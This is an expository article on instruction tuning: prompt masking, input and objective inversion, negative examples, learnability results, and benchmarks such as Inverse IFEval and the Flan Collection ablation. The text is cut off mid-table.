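# Reversed tasks and negative examples in instruction tuning, and whether they keep models from learning only the desired behaviour

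## What instruction tuning teaches, and what is added to it

Instruction tuning is the further training of a pretrained language model on instructions paired with the responses its builders want. A pretrained model has learned to predict the next piece of text, not to do what a user asks. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) reproduces two failures from early work with GPT. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", the model wrote "The small dog crossed the road." When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it wrote a similar request about the theory of gravity. Both outputs are likely continuations of the text but don't respond to the request. Instruction tuning trains the model on thousands, sometimes millions, of requests with good responses, until a response becomes the likely continuation.

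Most of these pairs show a sound request and a correct response. Some developers also include reversed tasks, questions based on a mistake, and wrong answers. They do this to add variety and in the hope that the model will cope better with inputs that break the usual pattern. *LLMs that Understand Processes* (Pyrih, Rebmann and van der Aa, 2025), a study of models that analyse business processes, claims that instructions about undesired behaviour help prevent overfitting "solely to desired process behavior". Overfitting means learning the training examples so closely that performance suffers on anything unlike them.

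### The loss and the masked prompt

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually stands there and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more likely. The measure of how badly the model did is the cross-entropy loss. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, write it for one training example as

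$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(C_j \mid I_1,\dots,I_m,\,C_1,\dots,C_{j-1})$$

Here $I_1,\dots,I_m$ are the tokens of the prompt and $C_1,\dots,C_n$ are the tokens of the target, which the model must learn to produce. For each target token, the loss takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, based on the whole prompt and the earlier target tokens, and then adds up the results. If the target is the single token "True", the loss is about 0.11 when the model gives it a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01. Confident mistakes therefore add the most to the loss. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this is the same next-token objective as in pretraining. It is supervised here because every instruction comes with a correct response.

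The formula makes whatever is in the target more probable, whether or not it is true. A correct answer benefits only because whoever built the dataset put it there. The probabilities at each position sum to one, so raising the probability of "True" lowers the probability of everything else, including "False". In this limited sense, every correct example already makes wrong answers to its own prompt less likely. But it doesn't show why those answers are wrong, or what to do with a different prompt.

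The sum covers only the target. The model conditions on the prompt but is not trained to predict it, a practice called prompt masking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument that a model needs to answer questions rather than predict them, and that loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts.

Shi and colleagues found that masking is not always best. They removed it, so that the model learned to predict the instruction as well as the response. On one dataset with long prompts and short answers, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 1.0, where a judge model compares responses with those of an older reference model, from 4.4 to 9.8 per cent. On LIMA, a set of about a thousand carefully chosen examples, the win rate barely changed (33.1 against 32.9). They attribute the gains to less overfitting and offer some evidence.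 Without masking, the loss was higher on the training data but lower on new instruction data, and the model's outputs resembled the training examples less. They suspect that models overfit more easily when answers are short, which matters for tasks with a paragraph-long prompt and a one-word answer.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, went further and gave prompt and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1. They trained 525 models from five base models and three datasets. The conventional setting (no weight on the prompt, full weight on the response) never gave the best average score for any pairing of model and dataset, and the best weighting beat it by 6.55 per cent on average. That figure is generous because it compares the best of 35 weightings with one fixed setting, so it cannot be negative. Still,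 both studies improved generalisation by changing the loss alone, without adding wrong or reversed examples, so there are simpler alternatives to augmentations meant to prevent overfitting.

Masking also affects what a model learns from a wrong answer. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) describes training sequences that include a wrong response but exclude it from the loss. The only target is the verdict that follows, a tag containing the word "No". Without the mask, the model would also be trained to produce the wrong response.

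### Measuring what an addition contributes

Builders of instruction datasets want a model that follows instructions in general, so they test it on held-out tasks, which are not represented in the training data. Tasks that are represented there are called held-in. The two can be hard to separate. Jurafsky and Martin note that one large collection, Super-NaturalInstructions, contains 25 datasets of textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), so removing one and training on the other 24 would hardly make entailment a new task.

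Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. They count a dataset as unseen only if the model trained on nothing from any cluster to which it belongs. They also dropped paraphrase data from training when testing entailment, because the two tasks are so similar. Reversed tasks make this separation more important. A model trained on the reverse of a held-out task has already seen that task's material, so a good score on the held-out task is weak evidence of generalisation.

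By this strict test, the 137-billion-parameter model FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets with no examples in the prompt. But instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters and smaller worse on held-out tasks. "Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" suggests that learning the training tasks may have used up these models' capacity. If so, adding more kinds of training task may not help a small model.

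Researchers use ablations to measure how much one part of training contributes. They remove that part, keep the rest and compare the results. When Wei and colleagues removed the natural-language instructions and trained on bare inputs and outputs, performance on held-out tasks fell substantially. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports two runs on the same model and the same 30,000 examples that differ only in prompt masking. The average score was 39.4 without masking and 38.7 with it, but one pair of runs is not enough to tell whether so small a gap would recur.

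An ablation is most informative when it changes one factor and keeps the others fixed. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning in Bangla, compares training on bare answers with training on worked solutions. It uses the same problems and identical masking in both conditions, so masking cannot explain a difference in results. Tests of reversed tasks and negative examples also need to control for the amount of data. A model trained with ten thousand added examples of either kind should be compared with one trained with ten thousand more ordinary examples.

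The choice of metric also matters, especially when the model has to tell valid cases from anomalous ones. If a model answers "valid" for all of 100 cases, of which 50 are valid and 50 anomalous, its accuracy is 50 per cent. The F1 score for a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's answers for that class that are right) and recall (the share of the class that the model identifies). For "valid", precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.667. For "anomalous", F1 is 0 because the model identifies none of the cases. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the classes, here 0.333.

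Random guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.5 on the same cases. A score well below that on evenly split data often points to label bias, the tendency to give one answer whatever the input. Macro F1 is even more useful on unbalanced data. With 90 valid cases and 10 anomalous ones, a model that always answers "valid" has an accuracy of 90 per cent but a macro F1 of 0.474.

### One application, several interventions

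A simple office procedure can serve as an example for all the variants. A clerk registers an application, reviews it and approves it, in that order. Pyrih and colleagues use the same case to illustrate an anomaly, in which somebody approves the application before reviewing it.

| Type of example | Prompt | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | May review come before approve? | True |
| Input inversion | Write a question to which the answer is "review". | Which step comes just before approve? |
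| Positive objective inversion | Which step may follow review? | Approve |
| Negative objective inversion | Which step would be invalid after approve? | Review |
| Faulty input | After approving an application, how long should the clerk wait before reviewing it? | The review belongs before the approval, so there is nothing to wait for. |
| Wrong output, imitated | May approve come before review? | True |

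The survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023) divides an example into an input, an output and a template that expresses the task or links the input to the output. This division helps distinguish the rows.

Input inversion swaps the input and output of a training example. An ordinary pair might have the question "Which step comes just before approve?" as input and "Review" as output, while the inverted pair gives the answer and asks for the question. Under prompt masking, only the output carries loss, so inversion trains the model to write the question instead of the answer. Up to three of the ten templates that Wei and colleagues wrote for each dataset "turned the task around", so a dataset for classifying film reviews also produced requests to write a review. The later Flan Collection also uses input inversion.

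Objective inversion changes the goal of the task. In the ordinary task, the model judges a pair of steps. In the positive inversion, it receives one step and has to supply another that makes a valid pair. This overlaps with input inversion, since "approve" has moved from the prompt into the target and the verdict "True" has moved into the wording of the prompt. The negative inversion, which asks for an invalid next step, has no counterpart in input inversion. Its target is a step that would be a mistake in practice but is the correct answer to the question. ("Register" would be just as correct, but the loss counts only the answer that the builder wrote down.) The requests for a valid and an invalid next step differ by two letters, and the model has to learn to give them opposite answers.

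In a faulty-input example, the prompt contains the error and the target is the right way to respond to it. Such examples are easy to confuse with ordinary questions about anomalies. "May approve come before review?", with the target "False", describes a bad order of steps, but the question itself is sound. Datasets for anomaly detection are full of such pairs even before augmentation. The clerk's question about waiting, however, takes the bad order for granted, and a model trained only to answer what it is asked may well reply with a number of days.

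Builders can use a wrong output in four ways. They can leave it in the target, as in the last row of the table, where the plain loss trains the model to imitate the error. They can move it into the prompt and train the model either to label it as wrong or to correct it. Or they can penalise it, which requires more than the formula above, because that formula can only raise the probability of a target. One common way to penalise it is preference training, a later stage that Jurafsky and Martin describe as using pairs of a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt.

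Researchers use "negative" for several different things. In the geometry-aware method, the negative sequences are wrong responses. The instructions for human annotators that Lou and colleagues describe may include a list of "things to avoid", which is negative material in a prompt whose target is correct. Pyrih and colleagues use the word both for inverted objectives and for a broader group of instructions about incorrect or incomplete behaviour. An instruction in the broader group might present the case "register, approve" and ask which step is missing, with "review" as the target. They make the claim about overfitting for this broader group and list the inversion of objectives as a separate practice. A good result for one of these interventions is therefore no evidence for the others, because they have different targets and train the model to do different things.

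## The argument that correct examples alone leave a model brittle

The loss is computed only on the targets, so a feature of the prompt matters in training only if it helps the model predict them. Suppose every application in the training data was registered, reviewed and approved in that order, and every question about it makes sense. A model that assumes its input is valid is then always right. Checking the order of the steps would not lower the loss, so training does not reward it. The model therefore treats an application that was approved before review like any other.

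This is the argument for adding anomalous examples, and the same reasoning motivates training on unanswerable questions. Its last step is weak because training on sound inputs, although it doesn't teach a model to check them, doesn't discourage checking either. A model that checks a sound input and finds nothing wrong still answers correctly. A model trained from scratch would never learn to check, but a pretrained model might already do so and continue.

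### What reading the input is worth

The effect of a lopsided dataset is easy to calculate. Take the task of judging whether the steps of a case are in a valid order, and let "valid" be the target in 98 per cent of the training examples. A model that never reads the case can do no better than to give "valid" a probability of 0.98 every time. Its average loss, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is

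$$-(0.98 \ln 0.98 + 0.02 \ln 0.02) \approx 0.020 + 0.078 = 0.098$$

A model that reads every case and judges it perfectly has a loss of zero, so when 2 per cent of cases are anomalies, reading can lower the loss by at most 0.098 nats. With no anomalies, reading can't lower the loss at all. The maximum reduction is 0.325 nats with 10 per cent anomalies and 0.693 with an even split, about seven times as much as with 2 per cent. In this sense, more anomalies put more pressure on the model to read the input, and much of the increase comes from the first few.

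The figure is an upper limit on the gain and doesn't determine how fast a model learns or which features of the input it learns to use. If a builder makes anomalies by shuffling the steps at random, many of them will begin with "approve", and a model can lower its loss a good deal by looking at the first word. It would then do badly on a case that begins properly but lacks its review. With balanced labels, a model gains from using the input, but the anomalies also have to be varied enough that it can't identify them from a simple cue.

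### Learning a language from correct examples only

E. Mark Gold gave the problem a mathematical form in 1967. In his setting a language is a set of strings, and a learner knows a class of possible languages but not which of them is the true one. The learner sees examples one at a time and guesses the language after each. It identifies the language in the limit if its guesses settle permanently on the right one. Gold compared a "text", which presents only strings that belong to the language, with an "informant", which presents all strings and labels each as inside or outside. The encyclopaedia article *Language identification in the limit* reports his result that a learner can identify the class of finite languages from text, but not the class of regular languages, which are those that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. With an informant, a learner can identify regular languages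 and much larger classes.

Suppose one office allows at most one review before approval, another allows at most two, and so on for every number, while one more office allows any number of reviews. No learner that sees only permitted cases can identify the rule in all of these offices. If it sees only cases with one review, it must eventually guess "at most one", or it would fail in the office with that limit. If cases with two reviews are then added, it must eventually guess "at most two" for the same reason. Continuing through every number makes the learner change its guess forever, so it never settles on "no limit", even though the whole sequence is an accurate record of the unlimited office. A single case with three reviews, marked "not allowed", would rule out the unlimited office and every limit of three or more.

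In 1980, Dana Angluin found the exact condition for learning a class of languages from correct examples alone. Each language must have a finite set of examples, called a telltale, that is not contained in any proper subset of that language that is also in the class. The unlimited office has no telltale, because any finite set of its cases also fits an office with some limit.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) extend the result to language models in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They represent the truth as a set of correct statements, $K$, and the model as the set of statements it can produce, $G$. A detector receives the members of $K$ one by one and can check whether a given statement belongs to $G$ or to one of the candidate sets. It succeeds if it eventually decides correctly whether $G$ is contained in $K$, meaning that every statement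 the model can produce is correct. They prove that a detector exists for a collection of candidates exactly when a learner could identify the members of that collection from correct examples. Most collections fail Angluin's condition for such identification, so no detector exists for them.

One of their illustrations seems to be mistaken, though the theorems don't depend on it. They say that no detector exists when the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. Yet a learner that always guesses the multiples of the smallest number it has seen will be right once the smallest number in the true set appears. The telltale set for the multiples of six, for example, contains only six. So positive examples can be enough for an infinite collection, depending on which alternatives the learner has to rule out.

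Labels change the result. If the detector sees every possible statement, each marked true or false, it can succeed for any countable collection. It simply reports no hallucination until it sees a statement marked false that the model can produce. Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training with human feedback, but the support is weak because the guarantee requires a label on every false statement eventually, sets no limit on computation and leaves out prompts. They leave open how many negative examples a detector needs, which a dataset builder would want to know.

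The theorem is also narrower than the general claim about brittleness, because it concerns telling right from wrong, which is harder than producing right answers. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, for any countable collection of infinite languages, a learner can eventually generate new, valid strings from correct examples alone. A model could therefore learn to suggest a permitted next step every time and still be unable to judge whether an odd case is permitted. By this reasoning, negative examples matter more for anomaly detection than for prediction. The negative examples that help in the theorem are also simply items labelled as incorrect, such as "May approve come before review?" with the target "False". The proof doesn't require tasks with swapped inputs or reversed goals.

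Gold's theorem has been controversial in the study of how children learn to speak. Johnson (2004) describes the argument that children who get no negative evidence must have some innate ability that keeps them from choosing too permissive a language, and notes that views differ on what the theorem shows. A pretrained language model doesn't start from a blank state either, because pretraining has already biased it toward some rules over others. The theorem doesn't account for this bias, since it requires success on every language in the class.

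### States that the expert never shows

A similar concern arises in research on imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert's recorded behaviour. The recordings cover only the situations the expert encountered. Once the learner makes a mistake, it may end up in a situation that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make another.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a bound on the damage in 2010. Let the learner err with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations the expert visits, over a run of $T$ steps, and let each bad step cost 1. There are $T$ chances to make the first mistake, and each can spoil up to $T$ steps, so the expected extra cost is at most

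$$T \cdot \varepsilon \cdot T = \varepsilon T^2$$

Over 100 steps, with one mistake per thousand steps, a learner that recovers at once makes 0.1 bad steps per run on average. One that never recovers makes about 4.9, and the bound is 10. Doubling the length of the run quadruples the bound.

In 2011, with Geoffrey Gordon, they published a remedy called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"). It lets the learner act, has the expert label each situation the learner reaches with the right action, and adds those examples to the training data. After several rounds the extra loss grows roughly in line with $T$ instead of $T^2$, provided the expert can recover from a mistake with limited further loss. In the terms used for instruction data, the added examples are faulty inputs with correct targets, because they pair bad situations with the right actions. DAgger never trains the learner to imitate a mistake.

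Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale had the same problem with *ChauffeurNet* (2018), a driving system that learned from human drivers. Even 30 million examples of good driving were not enough. They therefore shifted the recorded car off its path to create situations the drivers had avoided, including collisions and driving off the road. Copying all of this would have taught the system to drive badly, so they added losses that penalise such events.

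How far this applies to language models depends on the length of the answer. An early mistake in a long derivation can mislead the model for the rest of it, but a verdict of "True" or "False" is a single step, so the quadratic bound is not relevant. Both cases have the same gap in coverage, because the training examples show only what to do when nothing has gone wrong.

Process mining data usually lacks negative examples, because a log records what people did and rarely what they were not allowed to do. *Robust Process Discovery with Artificial Negative Events* (Goedertier, Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues, 2009) generates the missing examples. At each point in a recorded case, the method adds a negative event for every activity that did not come next in that case or in any similar one. A classifier then learns the conditions under which each activity can occur. For example, in a log of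 ordinary applications, "approve" never comes straight after "register", so the method marks it as impossible there.

The method has to assume that the log is reasonably complete. If the office may approve urgent applications without a review but did not do so in the period the log covers, the artificial negative is false and the classifier learns a ban that doesn't exist. Pyrih and colleagues avoid relying on frequency by asking what the names of the activities imply about their proper order, without giving the model any history. A model that has learned from pretraining what "review" and "approve" mean can flag the reversed order even if it has never seen a log from that office.

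### Whether tuning overwrites what pretraining taught

Pretraining text includes wrong answers on forums with the corrections underneath, lists of errata, exam questions with a fault in them and complaints about officials who signed something before reading it. A pretrained model has therefore been trained on both mistakes and reactions to them, so the claim that correct examples make it brittle has to be about tuning. Either tuning destroys some of that knowledge, or the model keeps it but no longer acts on it. Pyrih and colleagues suspect that tuning destroyed some of it in Llama, which drifted towards the answer "valid" afterwards.

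Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, tested how strongly tuned models keep to the conventions that annotators follow when writing instruction data. They turned each convention into a request that breaks it. Some requests are for code without comments, or for ten pieces of advice with no list or paragraph breaks. Others are for a set number of spelling mistakes, for wrong answers to easy questions, or for an answer based on a passage that contradicts the facts. One type resembles a stock problem but has a different question. For example, two friends run a 400-metre path at different speeds, and the model has to say how far each of them ran. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, across 23 fields. Other language models grade the answers, and their grades were right 98 per cent of the time on a sample checked by human experts.

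The type closest to the clerk's problem is "question correction", where the question has a fault that the model ought to point out. One example asks how many televisions two workshops assemble in 20 days at 36 and 40 a day. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. These are some of the scores on the English questions, out of 100:

| Model | All eight types | Question correction |
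|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 75.7 | 56.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 67.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54.2 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 40.3 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 49.2 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, non-thinking | 30.4 | 27.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking, meaning that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, helps models overcome their habits. Thinking does raise the Qwen models' overall scores, but it lowers their scores on question correction. The larger model scores 34.8 without thinking and 5.9 with it, and on the Chinese questions its score falls from 45.2 to 17.0. Each language has only 45 questions of this type, so one question changes the score by about two points, but the gap is far larger than that.

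In one transcript, Claude 4 Opus is asked for the weight of an empty cup. The cup weighs 150 grams with water in it, and 100 grams after someone pours out two-thirds of the water, so the empty cup weighs 75 grams. The options are 25, 35, 45 and 55. The model works out 75, remarks that there may be an issue with the problem, and then chooses 45 as "a reasonable middle value". This suggests that a model like this may still be able to check a problem, but has a strong habit of choosing one of the options.

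Repeated sampling also suggests that tuning shifts the probabilities of responses rather than erasing the ability to produce acceptable ones. When Zhang and colleagues drew 32 answers from each of five models and kept the best one, four of the five scored close to 90 or above it. Taking the best of 32 raises any model's score, but the result shows that the models can still produce acceptable responses. If tuning has only shifted the probabilities, further training could shift them back.

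The benchmark can't show that tuning caused the habit, because it includes no untuned model. Zhang and colleagues treat the low scores of the non-thinking Qwen models as a sign that the test works, but the thinking models also went through tuning. Some failures also look more like inability than habit. In one test, Claude 4 Opus had to add the letter "b" to the end of every word and made several mistakes, which is unsurprising for a model that processes text as tokens rather than letters.

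Later models score higher. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports overall scores between 69.3 and 80.9 for nine models, including 72.3 for GPT-5.2, 72.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 78.9 for ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro. In the 2025 tests, the best model scored about 76 and many scored below 60. ByteDance helped to write the benchmark, so its own models' results deserve some caution. The card also doesn't break the scores down by type, so the rise could come from formatting and typing tasks while faulty questions remain as hard as before.

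Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Superfluous Instruction*, looked for overfitting to the wording of the training prompts. They took three models tuned on FLAN templates and added a phrase to the test instructions that should make no difference, "without generating unrelated text". They then varied it, with ten synonyms for "unrelated" and eight nouns in place of "text", which gave 80 versions. The nouns, such as "questions" and "hypotheses", are frequent in the FLAN templates and characteristic of particular tasks there. As a control they made 70 versions with seven nouns that matter little in the templates, such as "messages" and "opinions". The tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBH, a set of 23 hard tasks with varied answer formats. Average accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

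| Model and test | No added phrase | Characteristic nouns | Control nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 XL (3B), MMLU | 47.1 | 46.3 | 46.9 |
| FLAN-T5 XL (3B), BBH | 33.7 | 27.3 | 28.6 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL (11B), MMLU | 52.5 | 46.9 | 47.7 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL (11B), BBH | 41.0 | 30.7 | 34.1 |
| FLAN-UL2 (20B), MMLU | 53.1 | 37.1 | 48.8 |
| FLAN-UL2 (20B), BBH | 34.5 | 16.7 | 25.0 |

Every model got worse when the instruction contained a harmless extra phrase, and on BBH the losses were large. The evidence that particular words cause the losses is weaker. In the two T5 models, the control nouns did almost as much harm as the characteristic ones. Only FLAN-UL2 shows a wide gap, and even there the effect varies from word to word. "Questions" lowered its MMLU score by 35.1 points and "answers" by only 1.2, although both rank high in the templates. The control noun "terms" lowered it by 14.8 points. Suzuki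 and colleagues suggest that "definitions", another harmful control noun, is common in a later version of the templates that they didn't use for their ranking. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

One case shows more clearly how a word can trigger a trained response. A BBH task asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether a sentence about sport is plausible. FLAN-T5 XXL often replied with an option label such as "(II)" instead. The FLAN templates use the word "plausible" in a multiple-choice task. Adding the superfluous phrase disrupted the trained response, so the model gave more yes-or-no answers and its accuracy rose to about 40 per cent. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected text exactly, so some of the losses elsewhere may come from the format of the answers rather than an inability to do the task.

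The FLAN templates already include inverted tasks, so whatever inverted tasks these models saw did not stop them from depending on the wording of their prompts. Without a model tuned on the same data minus those tasks, we can't tell whether the dependence would have been worse. The T5 and UL2 models were also not tested before tuning, and they might have handled the extra phrase just as badly. Suzuki and colleagues point out that popular datasets like FLAN contain only positive instructions. Earlier studies had found that models do badly when a word such as "plausible" becomes "implausible", but that could be either a general weakness with negation or a lack of practice.

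## Swapping input and output to make new tasks

For a labelled pair $(x, y)$, such as a review and its sentiment, the ordinary task asks for $y$ given $x$, and the inverted task asks for $x$ given $y$. Each pair can therefore be used for two tasks, and the builder only has to write another template.

| Pair | Ordinary task | Inverted task |
|---|---|---|
| Review and sentiment | Is this review positive or negative? (Target: the label) | "Write a negative yelp review." (Target: the review) |
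| Question and answer | "Answer the following question." (Target: the answer) | "Guess a question that has the answer…" (Target: the question) |

The request for a negative review comes from the data for FLAN, a 2021 model by Wei and colleagues. In a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a complaint about a haunted house with $30 tickets follows the request. The question-guessing prompt comes from the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), which Sanh, Webson and colleagues used to train a model called T0 in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021).

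### What an inverted example trains

The ordinary example lowers $-\log P(y \mid x)$ and the inverted one lowers $-\log P(x \mid y)$. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$\log P(x \mid y) = \log P(x) + \big[\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)\big]$$

The term $\log P(x)$ measures how likely the review is regardless of its sentiment, and the bracket measures how much the label adds to that. If half of the reviews are positive and half negative, the bracket is at most 0.693 nats on average, because that is all the information a choice between two equally common labels contains. Suppose a review has 100 tokens and the model's loss is 3 nats per token. Knowing the label can lower the total loss of 300 nats by only about 0.7 on average. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from predicting the words of a review in general, rather than from its sentiment.

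Answers to trivia questions are more specific. With 10,000 equally likely answers, an answer can give at most 9.2 nats of information about the question, about a fifth of the 45 nats of loss that a 15-token question would have at the same rate. The answer still rarely determines the question. One pair in P3 asks who was President when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared, and "Presidency of Harry S. Truman" is among the accepted answers. Thousands of other questions have that answer, but the loss is computed only on the one about the cartoon. The model can do no better than spread its probability over the questions people tend to ask about Truman.

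When the label is short, an inverted example does much the same as removing the prompt mask, since both train the model to predict the input. Some of the benefit of inversion may therefore come from the same reduction in overfitting that Shi and colleagues saw without the mask, and have little to do with reversing the task. Comparing inverted tasks with ordinary tasks trained without a mask would test this.

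Some pairs are unsuitable for inversion. WikiQA, a set of questions with candidate answers, labels each candidate as right or wrong. Most of its ordinary P3 templates use both kinds, for example by asking whether a suggested answer is correct. The inverted templates use only the right answers, because a model given a wrong answer would learn to write a question that the answer doesn't fit. Inversion therefore adds only correct pairs.

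The same applies to the clerk's applications. If every recorded case runs from registration through review to approval, the builder can ask the model for the next step, or give it a step and ask for the question. Neither version contains an approval without a review, so inverting a dataset without anomalies doesn't add any. If the dataset does contain labelled anomalies, the builder can ask the model to write one, which comes close to objective inversion.

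### Inverted tasks in the early collections

Wei and colleagues picked a template at random for each training example, so templates that reversed the task could account for up to about 30 per cent of a dataset's examples. In their main ablations, they varied the number of task clusters, the model size and the instructions, but didn't test the effect of the reversed templates separately.

P3 is larger and more varied. At the time of the T0 experiments, it held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. The 36 contributors who wrote them could change a dataset's task, for instance by asking for a document to fit a summary. P3 marks such prompts as not meant for the dataset's original task. Sanh and colleagues trained on them but did not test on them, because scores on a changed task would not be comparable with earlier results.

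They also tested whether these prompts help by training versions of T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, on the same datasets for the same number of steps, varying only the prompts. One version had a single original-task prompt per dataset. Another had all the original-task prompts, an average of 5.7 per dataset. The full model also had the changed tasks, which raised the average to 8.03. They evaluated each version on eleven datasets from four kinds of task that were absent from training.

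Going from one prompt to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on eight of the eleven datasets. Adding the changed tasks then raised the median on nine, and on eight the scores also varied less with the wording of the test prompt. If these extra prompts made no difference, nine or more increases would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because scores on datasets of the same kind tend to rise and fall together.

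A bigger problem with the comparison is that the number of prompts grew by 41 per cent along with their variety. Sanh and colleagues had just shown that adding ordinary prompts also helps. A fair test would have compared the changed tasks with 2.3 additional ordinary prompts per dataset.

The changed tasks are also a mixed group. P3 marks five of WikiQA's eleven prompts as changed. Two of these give an answer and ask for the question, while three ask for the topic. For HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts, P3 marks all five prompts as changed, although they are plain questions with openings such as "Combine facts and answer this". This is probably because Sanh and colleagues left out the accompanying passages, which were too long, so the model had to answer from memory. If they applied the marking strictly, the version trained only on original-task prompts was not trained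 on HotpotQA, so some of the gain could come from an extra dataset.

The T0 results weaken the worry, raised by the FLAN results, that small models lack the capacity for more kinds of task. Sanh and colleagues saw improvements in a model with 3 billion parameters. They offer a different architecture, a different pretraining objective and more varied prompts as possible explanations, but didn't test which of these mattered.

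Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, applied the approach to models of 30 and 175 billion parameters. Both outperformed their untuned versions on four benchmarks, including the FLAN and P3 tasks. Inversion was one of several techniques used, so the improvement can't be credited to it.

### Reversing the direction of a classifier

In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) used inversion for a different purpose. They trained GPT-2 Large (770 million parameters) to learn tasks from examples in the prompt. The ordinary version receives 16 solved examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_{16}, y_{16})$ and a new input, and must produce the label. The reversed version, called a noisy channel model, receives the examples with each label before its input, then a new label, and must produce the matching input.

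To classify an input at test time, the channel model computes how probable the input would be after each label and picks the label that gives the highest probability. This works because $P(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$, and Min and colleagues treat all labels as equally likely beforehand. Unlike T0 and FLAN, which train on both directions and answer in the ordinary one, the channel model trains and answers only in reverse.

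Each score below is an average over test tasks, using macro F1 for classification and accuracy for other tasks. The last two columns cover only test tasks from domains absent from training, such as finance or medicine.

| Training tasks → test tasks | Ordinary | Channel | Ordinary, new domains | Channel, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large datasets → small ones | 43.3 | 49.1 | 35.3 | 47.7 |
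| Classification → classification | 43.4 | 50.7 | 32.3 | 41.9 |
| Other tasks → classification | 38.1 | 50.6 | 28.1 | 48.0 |
| Question answering → question answering | 46.0 | 44.9 | 69.9 | 57.9 |
| Other tasks → question answering | 38.5 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 47.2 |
| Other tasks → entailment | 49.0 | 54.6 | 80.1 | 62.0 |
| Other tasks → paraphrase detection | 33.1 | 52.2 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

The channel model does better in six of the seven settings overall but in only four of seven in new domains, where it is 18 points behind on entailment. Some of these new-domain subsets must be small, as there are only eight entailment tasks in total. *MAML-en-LLM* (2024) repeated both kinds of training on the smaller GPT-2 Medium and also found the channel version ahead in some settings and well behind in others.

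Much of the advantage appears without training on reversed pairs. Before any such training, GPT-2 Large did better in all seven settings when Min and colleagues used it as a channel model, which predicts the input from the output. On paraphrase detection, it scored 45.4 as a channel model and 33.7 when used the ordinary way.

The paraphrase scores suggest why. After training, the ordinary model averaged 33.1, both overall and when Min and colleagues counted only the worst set of prompt examples for each task. Always giving the same answer on evenly split data would produce a similar score, a macro F1 of 0.333, so label bias is a likely explanation. A channel model, by contrast, has to compare how well each label accounts for the input.

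In anomaly detection, where label bias is a common failure, reversing the direction may help a model use the anomalies in its training data. It doesn't help if the data contains no labelled anomalies, because the channel model has to estimate how probable a case is given the label "anomalous" and can't learn this without examples.

### The Flan Collection ablation

The most direct test of input inversion is in *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, January 2023). They merged the main public instruction datasets into one collection of 1,836 tasks and trained a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on it. They doubted whether inversion would still help with so many tasks, so they removed it and compared the results. They did the same for worked reasoning (chain of thought), prompts that contain solved examples, and the weights that balance the data sources.

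Each cell gives the score without solved examples in the prompt, then the score with them.

| Training data | Held-in tasks | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 73.8 / 74.8 | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 |
| Without input inversion | 73.8 / 74.1 | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 |
| Without chain of thought | 73.3 / 73.2 | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 30.0 |
| Without balancing | 71.2 / 73.1 | 45.4 / 45.8 | 15.1 / 24.3 |
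| Without solved examples | 72.5 / 62.2 | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 |

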